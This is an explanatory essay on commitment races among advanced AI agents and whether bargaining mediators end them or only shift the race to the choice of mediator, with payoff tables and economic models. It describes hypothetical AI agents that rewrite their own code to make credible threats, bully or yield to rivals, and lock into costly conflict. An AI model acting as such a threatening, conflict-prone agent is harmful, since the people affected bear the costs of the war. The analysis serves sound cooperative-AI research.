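# Commitment Races over the Choice of a Bargaining Mediator

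## Background on commitment races and mediators

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before the others, so all of them commit earlier than is good for them collectively. The idea belongs to bargaining theory. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and diplomacy. Commitment races particularly interest people who study advanced AI, because AI agents may be able to bind themselves in ways that humans cannot. One proposed solution is a mediator, a third party that decides how to divide the resources between the two sides. Critics object that agents could then race over the choice of mediator instead.

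### Commitment, credibility and Chicken

A commitment is a step an agent takes to bind its own later behaviour. A person can do this by signing a contract, and an AI agent might do it by rewriting part of itself. DiGiovanni therefore counts a change to an agent's values or decision procedure as a commitment, along with handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a certain rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates unilateral commitment devices, which a single agent can operate, from multilateral ones such as legal contracts, which need the consent of several agents. Commitments can also be conditional, and a set of unilateral promises of the form "I will if you will" can amount to one unconditional joint promise.

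A commitment influences the other side only if it is credible, meaning that the other side can verify it and has reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. Humans find it hard to make credible commitments because they can usually change their minds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. If the commitment turns out to be a mistake, the inability to intervene also makes it hard to undo.

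The game of Chicken is the usual illustration of what a player can gain from a credible commitment. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Straight** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by swerving if the other goes straight (2 rather than 0) and by going straight if the other swerves (8 rather than 5). Each driver wants to know what the other will do and, more importantly, wants the other to be sure of what they will do themselves. One driver can make the other sure by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it out the window in plain view. The other driver can then get only 2 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and so swerves. By giving up the option to swerve,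 the first driver gets 8, which is 3 more than if both had swerved.

The table can be read as a bargain between two agents over how to divide 10 units. Going straight means making a binding demand for 8, and swerving means staying flexible. Two flexible agents split the units evenly. A flexible agent that faces a binding demand takes the remaining 2. If both agents make binding demands, the demands total 16, so there is no agreement and each agent gets its conflict payoff, which here is 0. A conflict payoff can be much worse than a poor deal. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes conflict as a costly war that hurts both agents, and notes that each might still accept some risk of war to improve its bargaining position.

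Economists have long studied this structure. Dutta (2023) traces the view of bargaining as a struggle between the players to Schelling's writings of 1956 and 1960. Pei (2025) presents a recent model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. In every period, two players choose between staying flexible and paying a cost to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If their committed demands are incompatible, the conflict destroys that period's surplus.

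### The race to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, stated the general problem for AI in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He writes about agents that are "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning that they choose actions entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. If someone has unfairly left such an agent with only bad options, it accepts the situation as given and chooses the best of them.

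An agent like that will make threats. If the victim might give in and won't retaliate, a threat has good expected consequences, and nothing else counts against it. The same agent will also yield to threats. Once a credible one is on the table, resisting costs more than complying, and the other side's bad behaviour carries no weight. Kokotajlo calls consequentialists "bullies" and "cowards" for these two habits, and when two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does. Reputation keeps this in check in ordinary life: a child who hands over lunch money today invites another demand tomorrow, and so has a forward-looking reason to refuse. Kokotajlo expects the check to fail where the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little. Even repeated dealings are no guarantee, by the folk theorem, which says roughly that repeated games have a very wide range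 of equilibria, lopsided ones included. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

Each agent learns about the other and makes choices along its own timeline. Whether it moves first or second depends on whether it had learned of the other's commitment when it chose, not on clock time. If one agent binds itself on Monday and the other does so on Friday without knowing what happened on Monday, the later agent is at no disadvantage for being late. But if an agent studies its rival's code on Sunday, works out what the rival will commit to on Monday, and reduces its own demand to fit, it has moved second even though it acted a day earlier.

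A forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), concludes from this that an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other's commitment, so it has plenty of time to think before then. The post's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do well to yield to any rival that had committed without foreseeing that the agent would yield, in which case the early, blunt commitment wins.

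If the agent that learns of a commitment is the one that adapts, an agent can benefit from not learning of others' commitments. DiGiovanni describes an agent, Alice, that has a sophisticated strategy in mind but cannot yet commit to it. Alice might block news of the commitments of another agent, Bob, to show Bob that a high demand would have no influence. Bob might do the same.

Two agents that both commit without checking whether the other has committed can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In the Chicken table, reasonable-looking choices can lead to this outcome. Let q be an agent's estimate of the chance that the other has already bound itself to demand 8. Committing to 8 yields 8(1 − q) on average, since the agent gets 8 if the other is still flexible and nothing otherwise. Staying flexible yields 5(1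 − q) + 2q, so committing is better whenever q is below 0.6. If both agents put the chance at one half, each expects 4 from committing and 3.5 from staying flexible, so both commit and get nothing. Agents with accurate estimates can still collide. If each agent commits 60 percent of the time and each knows this about the other, neither can gain by changing its strategy, yet they collide in 36 percent of encounters and average 3.2 units each, compared with 5 if both stayed flexible.

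The agents don't have to be greedy for this to happen. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI agents think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They disagree only about what counts as bullying, because each uses a different bargaining solution, which is a rule for picking one split from all the feasible ones. The Nash solution picks the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their conflict payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient split at which both parties receive the same fraction of the largest gain each could get without pushing the other below its conflict payoff. The two rules give the same split when the parties' positions are symmetrical, but may not otherwise. One agent treats any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other does the same for any demand above the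 Kalai-Smorodinsky share. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Kokotajlo expects even agents capable of foreseeing this problem to commit much too early, instead of waiting to choose a better commitment. He grants that they will weigh the urge to commit against the wish to learn more first, but expects the urge to win too soon. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping to take the larger part of a pot or letting it grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each does best by stopping just before the other would.

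Another reason for doubt is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so they may be rare among AI agents too. Kokotajlo replies in part that an AI agent could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, and could make it credible more easily than a person can. Some such agents might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reputation to lose. Kokotajlo describes his claims as "weakly held" and does not present disaster as the default. How widely the argument applies depends on how closely advanced AI agents will resemble consequentialists in the narrow sense, which is as much a question of how people build them as of game theory.

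### What a mediator does

In game theory, a mediator is a reliable third party that can act for the players who let it but cannot compel the rest. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) defines the concept formally, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the definition. A mediator consists of a finite set of messages that each agent may send to it and a plan for every group of agents that might send them. The plan turns the group's messages into moves for its members, which can be random and can depend on one another. An agent that sends no message plays for itself.

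In the simplest case, an agent has only one possible message, meaning "act for me", and sending it is delegating. In the notation of *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), player i picks a move sᵢ and a number dᵢ, which is 1 if the player delegates and 0 otherwise. The mediator must keep sᵢ when dᵢ = 0 and may replace it with any other move when dᵢ = 1.

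Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, discuss other kinds of mediators, which restrict the available options, offer payments, recommend moves or control what the players know. Mediators that act on the players' behalf are the most relevant to commitment races, because a player who delegates to one makes a commitment and can no longer choose a different move.

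The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such a mediator can achieve. Two players each cooperate or defect. In the version Ivanov and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player loses 5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does (7 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −5), so both defect and get 0. Adding a mediator gives each player a third move, "delegate", which Ivanov and colleagues label "commit". The mediator follows a public rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player.

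| | Defect | Cooperate | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Delegate** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

For the row player, delegating and defecting both give 0 if the other player defects, because the mediator then defects too, and both give 7 if the other player cooperates. If the other player delegates, delegating gives 2 and defecting gives 0. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is better in one case, which makes it a weakly dominant move. But a player who is certain that the other will defect has no reason to prefer delegating, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the enlarged game, though either player could switch to delegating without lowering their payoff.

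The mediator cooperates only if both players delegate, which removes the incentive to stay out. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, a lone delegator would get −5 and the other player would get 7. Under the actual rule, staying out earns nothing. How a mediator should treat players who stay out is harder to settle in other games. Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, analyzes a version with payoffs of 4 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and finds that the outcome in which both players delegate is stable even if they can change course together, since no joint alternative is better for both.

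### Handing the split to a mediator

A bargaining mediator needs more information from the agents than "act for me". In the earlier example of splitting 10 units, each agent tells the mediator what it values and what it would get from conflict. The mediator takes both reports at once, applies a bargaining solution that the agents knew in advance, and chooses one split, such as 5 and 5. That split takes effect because both agents have delegated to the mediator.

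Using a mediator removes the race over demands because the mediator's rule ignores the order in which the agents made up their minds. In Chicken, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel gains because the other driver sees that it is missing and adapts. Under the mediator's rule, an agent that announced a demand for 8 an hour earlier gets the same share as one that kept quiet. Incompatible demands cannot arise either, because the mediator selects a single split. This works only if the rule ignores demands. If a mediator accepted "I have bound myself never to take less than 8" as a fact about an agent's interests, agents could again race to commit, this time through their reports to the mediator.

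An AI mediator could be a language model that both sides can check and neither can tamper with. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed using a capable model as a trusted third party in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. Duddu and He (2026) built a working design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, where the model runs inside secure hardware that gives every party signed evidence of what code it is running. They tested it on questions about private documents, sets and databases, but not on bargaining.

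Verification of this kind tells the parties what they are accepting, but both must still choose to accept, because a mediator with one client controls only one side of the bargain. They must also accept the same mediator. Suppose one agent delegates to a mediator that would award that agent 6 of the 10 units, while the second agent delegates to a different mediator that would award the second agent 5. The awards add up to 11, so the agents again have incompatible demands. Agreement is a practical requirement even in a toy problem that Shumailov and colleagues discuss, where two people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The two must first agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs.

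Existing theory offers only partial assurance that agents will accept a mediator. Ivanov and colleagues report that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that symmetric games always have a mediator that achieves the best total payoff and that all players can accept in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover two agents with different wants and different conflict payoffs, because their game is not symmetric. Ivanov and colleagues also found that agents may refuse to delegate to mediators trained only to maximise the players' total payoff, either because their interests differ from the mediator's or because they can exploit the agents that did delegate.

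Agents can commit to more than a flat demand or refusal. In DiGiovanni's model, a program is a conditional commitment that can depend on what the other side has committed to. In a simple example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it accepts no less than 50 percent and fights if the two disagree. If Bob has committed to demanding 70 percent, Alice's program leads to conflict. Programs can also respond to other features of the situation, possibly including which mediator is on offer.

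DiGiovanni divides an encounter into the periods before and after each agent knows which program the other has committed to. In the first period, the agents are already choosing what to commit to, what to learn about each other and how long to think. Madmon and Tennenholtz study an even earlier stage, when people and companies decide which agents to deploy, and treat that decision as a separate game. A mediator acts only for parties that have accepted it, so it cannot control any of these earlier choices. Whether it ends the race therefore depends on what agents that can commit would do before accepting it.

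## The case that mediators only move the race up a level

Before mediation begins, each agent needs an acceptance rule, a policy that sets the probability with which it will accept each mediator. The objection to mediators is that agents can commit to acceptance rules as easily as to demands, and have the same reason to do it early. Mediators would then replace the race over demands with a meta-level race, a commitment race over acceptance rules.

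No published work seems to state this argument in full. Its steps appear separately in exchanges between researchers, a 2026 model of bargaining between AI agents, and economic theory going back to the 1950s.

### The argument step by step

Supporters of mediators already accept that an agent can decline a mediator. They also have to accept that agents can bind themselves, because delegating to a mediator is a commitment. If an AI agent can alter its code so that it must follow a mediator's decision, it can probably also alter its code so that it never delegates to a mediator that would award it less than 70 percent. It can also prove this change to the other side if it can prove the first one.

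The next premise is that the choice of mediator affects the split. Two mediators can be equally honest and open to inspection and still award different splits, because they use different bargaining solutions or make different estimates of what each side would get from conflict. An agent that can predict these splits will prefer mediators that give it a larger share.

The argument also assumes that agents adapt to commitments they learn about, as Kokotajlo's "cowards" do. Suppose Bob learns that Alice has committed to accepting only one mediator. Bob can either accept that mediator or end up in conflict, so he accepts if the mediator would award him more than he would get from conflict.

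So Alice and Bob each gain by binding themselves first. If each acts before learning what the other has done, they may commit to rules that no single mediator can satisfy. Both then get their conflict payoffs, even though an available mediator would have given them both a decent deal.

This problem arises even if the mediator is impartial and its rule ignores the order in which the agents made their demands, because the race is over before the mediator receives any reports. Adding another mediator to choose between the mediators doesn't obviously help. The agents would have to accept that one too, and Alice could commit to accepting it only if it would choose the mediator she wants.

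### Refusing all mediators and refusing most of them

An agent could commit never to delegate to any mediator (blanket refusal), or it could commit to delegate only to mediators that guarantee it a certain share (selective acceptance).

Refusing all mediators only returns the agents to direct bargaining, where they can race over demands as before. This makes sense only if the agent expects to get more from direct bargaining than from a mediator. An agent might expect this because it can commit faster than its rival, or because it has already committed to a high demand that a mediator would ignore. Both agents can believe that they will get more than half through direct bargaining, although at most one can be right.

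Selective acceptance requires a mediator that would award the agent what it wants, but it doesn't require any advantage in direct bargaining, because the agent still intends to use a mediator. Such a mediator may be easy to get when mediators are AI systems, since an agent that can train or instruct a model could produce one. But if the only available mediator would split everything evenly, an agent that insists on 70 percent is in effect refusing all mediators.

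Selective acceptance is also easier to disguise than rejecting every mediator, which is plainly obstructive. An agent that accepts only mediators using the Nash solution may be acting on principle, or may have noticed that the Nash solution gives it more in this dispute. This ambiguity makes it harder to penalise agents for refusing.

When mediators of every kind are available, accepting only some of them is equivalent to making a demand. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, Alice accepts only mediators that award her at least *a*, and Bob accepts only those that award him at least *b*. A mediator acceptable to both exists only if *a* + *b* is at most 100. Demands of *a* and *b* are compatible under the same condition, so any race over demands has an exact counterpart in a race over acceptance rules.

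### A worked example

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have 100 units to divide, and each gets 10 if they don't reach an agreement. Three mediators are available. One would award Alice 70 and Bob 30, another would award them 50 each, and the third would award Alice 30 and Bob 70. Each agent either accepts any mediator or holds out for the one that would award it 70.

If both agents accept any mediator, they use the one that splits the units evenly. Tossing a coin between the two lopsided mediators would give the same split on average. If one agent holds out, the other accepts the holdout's favourite. If both hold out, they can't agree on a mediator. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

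| | Bob accepts any | Bob holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts any** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Alice holds out** | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

This is again a game of Chicken, because each agent does better by holding out if the other accepts any mediator (70 rather than 50), but better by accepting any mediator if the other holds out (30 rather than 10). If Alice commits to holding out and Bob sees it, Bob does best to accept, which gives him 30 and Alice 70.

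Now suppose that neither agent can see the other's choice, and let *p* be the probability that the other agent holds out. Accepting any mediator yields 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 50 − 20*p*. Holding out yields 70(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 70 − 60*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so there is an equilibrium in which each agent holds out half the time. All four cells of the table are then equally likely, so a quarter of encounters end in conflict. Each agent averages 40 units instead of the 50 it would get if both accepted any mediator.

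The same table describes two agents that have no mediator and choose between staying flexible and making a binding demand for 70. So in this example, offering the agents three mediators hasn't improved their position.

Refusing every mediator is less attractive here than accepting only some, unless the agent has a head start. Suppose direct bargaining follows the same table, with demanding 70 in place of holding out. An agent with no advantage would then average 40, 10 less than it would get from the even-handed mediator. An agent certain to commit first, and to have its commitment seen, would get 70.

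How much agents lose from the race depends on how lopsided the available mediators are. If an agent gets a share *d* from its favourite mediator, the probability of holding out in the mixed equilibrium is (*d* − 50)/40, for *d* between 50 and 90.

| Share from favourite mediator | Chance that each agent holds out | Chance of conflict | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 6.25% | 47.5 |
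| 70 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 80 | 75% | 56.25% | 27.5 |

Both agents would therefore benefit from excluding the most lopsided mediators in advance. But they would have to agree on which ones to exclude, and that agreement is open to the same objection.

The example leaves out an important acceptance rule, which is to insist on at least 50. An agent with this rule gets 50 against any agent that isn't a holdout and 10 against one that is. If both agents insist on 50, neither can gain by changing its rule, because holding out would get it only 10. So the larger game does have an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted.

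That equilibrium is fragile if the agents choose without seeing each other's rules. Against an agent that insists on 50, accepting any mediator does just as well as insisting, and against a holdout it gets 30 rather than 10. So even a tiny chance of meeting a holdout is a reason to stop insisting, and once one agent stops, the other gains by holding out. Insisting on 50 works much better if the other side sees the commitment in time, because a would-be holdout then learns that it can have 50 or 10, and takes 50. This gives even a fair-minded agent a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo argues more generally that agents want to be first with commitments that protect them from exploitation as well as with those that exploit others.

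### The steps in published work

The closest thing to a published statement of the objection is a remark by Jesse Clifton, who researches conflict between AI systems. In reply to Kokotajlo, Clifton suggested that agents could relieve the pressure to commit before thinking by committing only to a procedure. When two agents met, they would follow a protocol to agree on a model of the world, using everything they had learned by then, and apply a bargaining solution such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky to it. Clifton added that each agent must still decide which solutions it considers acceptable, and that this is an equilibrium selection problem. Several outcomes are stable, different parties prefer different ones, and the procedure doesn't determine which one they will reach. Choosing the protocol raises a similar problem. A mediator is one way to carry out such a procedure, so Clifton's remark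 applies to mediators too.

Clifton hoped that agents could make their commitments flexible enough to avoid this. For example, an agent might follow its preferred protocol unless the other side gave reasons to deviate that persuaded some trusted part of the agent. Kokotajlo liked the idea but wanted a stronger reason to think it was safe, because he had seen other promising commitments turn out to be dangerous.

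Kokotajlo is also sceptical that conditional commitments in general solve the problem. They are still commitments, so an agent must choose which ones to make and when. For example, an agent might plan to refuse lopsided mediators, with some exceptions, but working out the right exceptions could take a very long time. While doing so, the agent might realise that a certain kind of rival will insist on a lopsided mediator whatever the agent does. If it then makes an exception for that rival, it has given in.

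A side could make an exception and hold out only until it learns that the other side is holding out too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers a clause like this in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could avoid this conflict by each promising to revoke its demand if the other's is incompatible. But each might expect a rival who knows about the promise to exploit it by demanding more, and so prefer a demand that it can't revoke.

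The acceptance game supports this. Suppose an agent holds out for 70 but reverts to accepting any mediator if it sees the other agent holding out. Two such agents both back down and get 50 each. Against a firm holdout, the revocable holdout backs down alone and gets 30 to the other's 70. Two firm holdouts get 10 each. These are the payoffs in the original table, with revocable holdouts in place of agents that accept any mediator. Holding out revocably raises an agent's payoff to 70 against rivals that accept any mediator, but it does not remove the incentive to be firm.

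### The phase before bargaining

A meta-level race could take place in the first of the two periods in DiGiovanni's model, before both agents know which program the other has committed to. This period has no fixed end date. When it ends depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's. During this period, they can also develop new ways to commit.

DiGiovanni expects that an agent may want to make some partial or "meta" commitments early and delay choosing a complete program until it has learned more. An acceptance rule would be a partial commitment, since ruling out certain mediators narrows the agent's choice of program without settling it.

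All this makes a meta-level race possible, but DiGiovanni doesn't discuss mediators that decide the split. Partial commitments also needn't be hostile. One example in the model is a strong norm of impartiality in bargaining, written into a public specification of how an AI should behave. An agent with that norm would have committed early to something like accepting even-handed mediators.

The 40-unit average in the acceptance game assumes that agents estimate each other's behaviour correctly, and the model drops this assumption too. If Alice and Bob each think there is a 40 percent chance that the other will hold out, both hold out and get 10. If they each think the chance is 60 percent, both accept any mediator and get 50. A meta-level race could therefore turn out much worse or much better than the equilibrium average, depending on what the agents believe before they meet.

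### What economic models find

Economists have studied simultaneous commitments to demands, which have the same structure as a race over AI mediators, though they have not modelled that race itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) contains an informal version. Schelling imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the parties bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

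Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies it. Two players announce demands at the same time. Each then learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other's. The cost is either zero or more than the whole pie. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses whether to stick to its demand or back down. When both have the high cost, neither backs down and both get nothing.

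Let *q* be the probability that a player has the high cost. Dutta shows that for any *q* between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which disagreement occurs with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Commitments are then unlikely to stick, and a player whose rival can probably back down has good reason to try an aggressive demand.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) reaches a bleaker result. In their model, negotiators can attempt to make a binding commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. If attempts to commit never fail, the surviving outcomes are that one side or the other gets everything, or that conflict is highly likely. If attempts succeed with probability *q* below 1, the only surviving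 outcome is that both sides demand everything and conflict occurs with probability *q*², so commitments that work 90 percent of the time would lead to conflict in 81 percent of cases.

If these results carry over to acceptance rules, the worked example is too optimistic, because agents would hold out for mediators that award them everything. But the results depend on how agents back down. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the chance that a commitment holds is the same no matter how greedy the demand is. In Dutta's model, players choose whether to back down. The cost of doing so can take any value in a range, and players observe it with slight errors. A greedier demand then makes conceding less attractive to the other player, who becomes more likely to stand firm, and this discourages greedy demands. If both players face the same uncertain cost, disagreement never occurs in equilibrium.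 If their costs are independent and tend to be high enough, an even split is an equilibrium and disagreement is not.

Which model fits AI agents better depends on how they bind themselves. An agent that stakes its reputation or a deposit on refusing a mediator can still change its mind by giving up the stake, as in Dutta's version. If it instead deletes its own ability to delegate, it can't change its mind, and its situation is closer to the models in which conflict is hard to avoid.

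People also behave less aggressively than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One participant proposed a split and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first commit irrevocably to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A purely self-interested responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2. Most responders committed to roughly half or a little more.

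When both participants could commit simultaneously, their commitments clustered even more tightly around an even split, and in the later rounds they wasted almost no money. This looks like the equilibrium in which both agents insist on 50. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. The experiment shows that the ability to commit need not produce a destructive race, at least among people who share an obvious standard of fairness and are playing for small sums. We can infer much less from it about agents that care only about their own share, or about disputes in which the parties have different ideas of an even split.

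### Conditions the argument needs

The objection is strongest when all of the following hold:

- Agents can bind their acceptance rules before a mediator is in place and prove it to each other. If they can verify commitments only through the mediator itself, they can't start the race without it.
- A holdout has something better than the even split to hold out for, either from a favourable mediator or from direct bargaining.
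- The unfavourable mediator is still better than conflict for the agent that gives way. In the example, Bob prefers 30 to 10. If each agent could get 35 without an agreement, Bob would turn down Alice's favourite mediator and Alice would do better to accept 50.
- Agents do give way when it is in their immediate interest. If Bob refused lopsided mediators often enough, even at a cost to himself, holding out would stop being profitable for Alice.
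- Agents can't undo their commitments after a collision. Two holdouts with 10 each could have 50 each, so both have a strong incentive to renegotiate.

Schelling's essay gives a reason to take the last condition seriously. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. This appears to force the seller to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling concludes that a contractual commitment mostly shifts the negotiation to another place and other people. An agent that had rewritten its own code to refuse mediators might avoid this weakness, but one that relied on an outside party to enforce its refusal would have it, unless that party was hard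 to reach or had a reputation for never renegotiating.

An unfair outcome also requires weaker conditions than a destructive one. If agents can verify each other's commitments instantly, the faster agent gets 70, the slower one gets 30, and nothing is wasted. Conflict requires the agents to commit without knowing each other's commitments, or to refuse to adapt once they learn them.

### Whether the regress has a natural end

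An agent that cares only about its share can commit to refusing any procedure, at any level, that doesn't guarantee it 70 units. This single commitment covers every mediator, including those not yet invented. It therefore cuts short the infinite regress that the objection seems to lead to, with races over mediators, then over ways of choosing mediators, and so on. For such agents, the extra levels make no difference, and they are back in the acceptance game above.

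The regress could end better if agents also care about how they reach a decision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worried that choosing a decision rule requires another rule, and so on without end. *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) argues that this worry is unfounded because people's preferences over rules are limited in complexity and follow some coherent principle. Hardly anyone would insist on one kind of voting rule for decisions, a conflicting kind for choosing that rule, and another for choosing the rule that chooses it.

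In their example, two friends want to eat at one restaurant and a third prefers another. If the third friend accepts majority rule as fair, all three can accept the result. But if each cares only about the restaurant, they can't all be satisfied. Likewise, an agent that values impartial procedures might accept an even-handed mediator that awards it less than it could have won. But an agent that values only its share will, if its preferences are coherent, want the same 70 units at every level.

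Another possible stopping point is a rule that would choose itself. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would beat it in a vote held under that rule, and they find that some groups have no self-stable rule. The difficulty with mediators is that too many would pass a similar test. A mediator that always favours Alice would choose itself if asked to choose a mediator for both parties, and so would one that always favours Bob.

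A more promising result comes from Eric van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), which treats the choice of a bargaining solution as a game. Each player picks a solution and demands what it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that would give either player more than they demanded, then apply their solutions again to what remains. Van Damme considers only solutions that satisfy certain standard axioms, including efficiency and symmetry. Among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. So agents that disagree about which solution to use could, in principle, settle on Nash without anyone imposing it.

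This ends the regress only for agents that already accept the symmetry axiom and van Damme's mechanism for dealing with incompatible demands. The axiom excludes the mediators that caused the problem in the worked example, since every symmetric and efficient solution would split those 100 units evenly. Van Damme's mechanism isn't the only candidate. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* discusses a rival by Chun, which also singles out one solution, and criticises both mechanisms. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's can produce inefficient outcomes and proposes a modified version. If two mechanisms favoured different parties, agents would again have a reason to commit to one of them.

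Buchanan and Tullock stopped their own regress by requiring unanimous consent to the rules. The same principle could naturally apply to mediators, but it gives every party a veto, which a holdout can use. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below a certain threshold, where declarations bind with some fixed probability. The model always has an inefficient equilibrium if proposals need unanimous support, but every equilibrium is efficient if they need only a majority or a supermajority. A large group of agents might therefore avoid a destructive race over mediators by letting most of its members choose one for everyone. With only two agents, a majority consists of both of them, so each keeps its veto.

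## The reply that updateless agents would not race

The argument for a meta-level race assumes that agents give way to commitments they learn about. If Bob turned down lopsided mediators often enough, Alice would gain nothing by insisting on one, however early she committed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory, expects sufficiently rational agents to refuse in this way. He thinks commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to a rival who seems committed.

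He has in mind updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best given their prior beliefs, even after learning what others have done.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

The Counterfactual Mugging thought experiment shows how updateless agents differ from others. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common, refuse to pay at that point, although before the toss both would have favoured agreeing to pay.

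An updateless agent pays. The computer engineer Wei Dai first described the theory behind this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which imagines an AI that knows its own source code, has a string of data X containing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure formally. Before looking at X, the algorithm considers every policy *f*, meaning every way of matching outputs to possible inputs, and calculates its expected utility:

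EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes E. M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows policy *f*, and U(E) is the algorithm's utility for E. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest sum, and only then reads X and looks up the policy's output for X.

Suppose Bob reasons like this in the acceptance game, where the even-handed split is 50 units each, a holdout's favourite mediator splits the units 70 to 30, and conflict leaves each agent with 10. Some rivals will predict his policy and hold out only if that gets them more units. If he would accept any mediator, they hold out and he gets 30. If he would refuse lopsided mediators, they settle for the even-handed one and he gets 50. Other rivals will hold out whatever he does. If *p* is the probability of meeting one of those, refusing gives Bob 50(1 − *p*) + 10*p* on average, while accepting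 gives him 30 either way. Refusing is better as long as *p* is below one half.

When Bob later learns that Alice has committed to holding out, he keeps his policy, because his calculation already covered that case. Her committing first doesn't matter either. If she did so after predicting how agents like Bob respond to holdouts, his policy influenced her choice, even if he adopted it years later.

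An updateless agent can still learn. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), describing learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on anything it finds out. It decides in advance which discoveries will affect which actions.

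### Accepting just rarely enough

Yudkowsky illustrates his view with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who considers $5 fair could reject every smaller offer, which would give proposers no reason to make one. But the responder would get nothing whenever a proposer made such an offer anyway.

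Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would expect more from a fair one. If the proposer offers $4 out of $10, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 an even split would give. If the offer is $1, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/9, because the proposer would keep $9. The rule doesn't punish greedy offers any more than this, because the proposer may have a different idea of what is fair.

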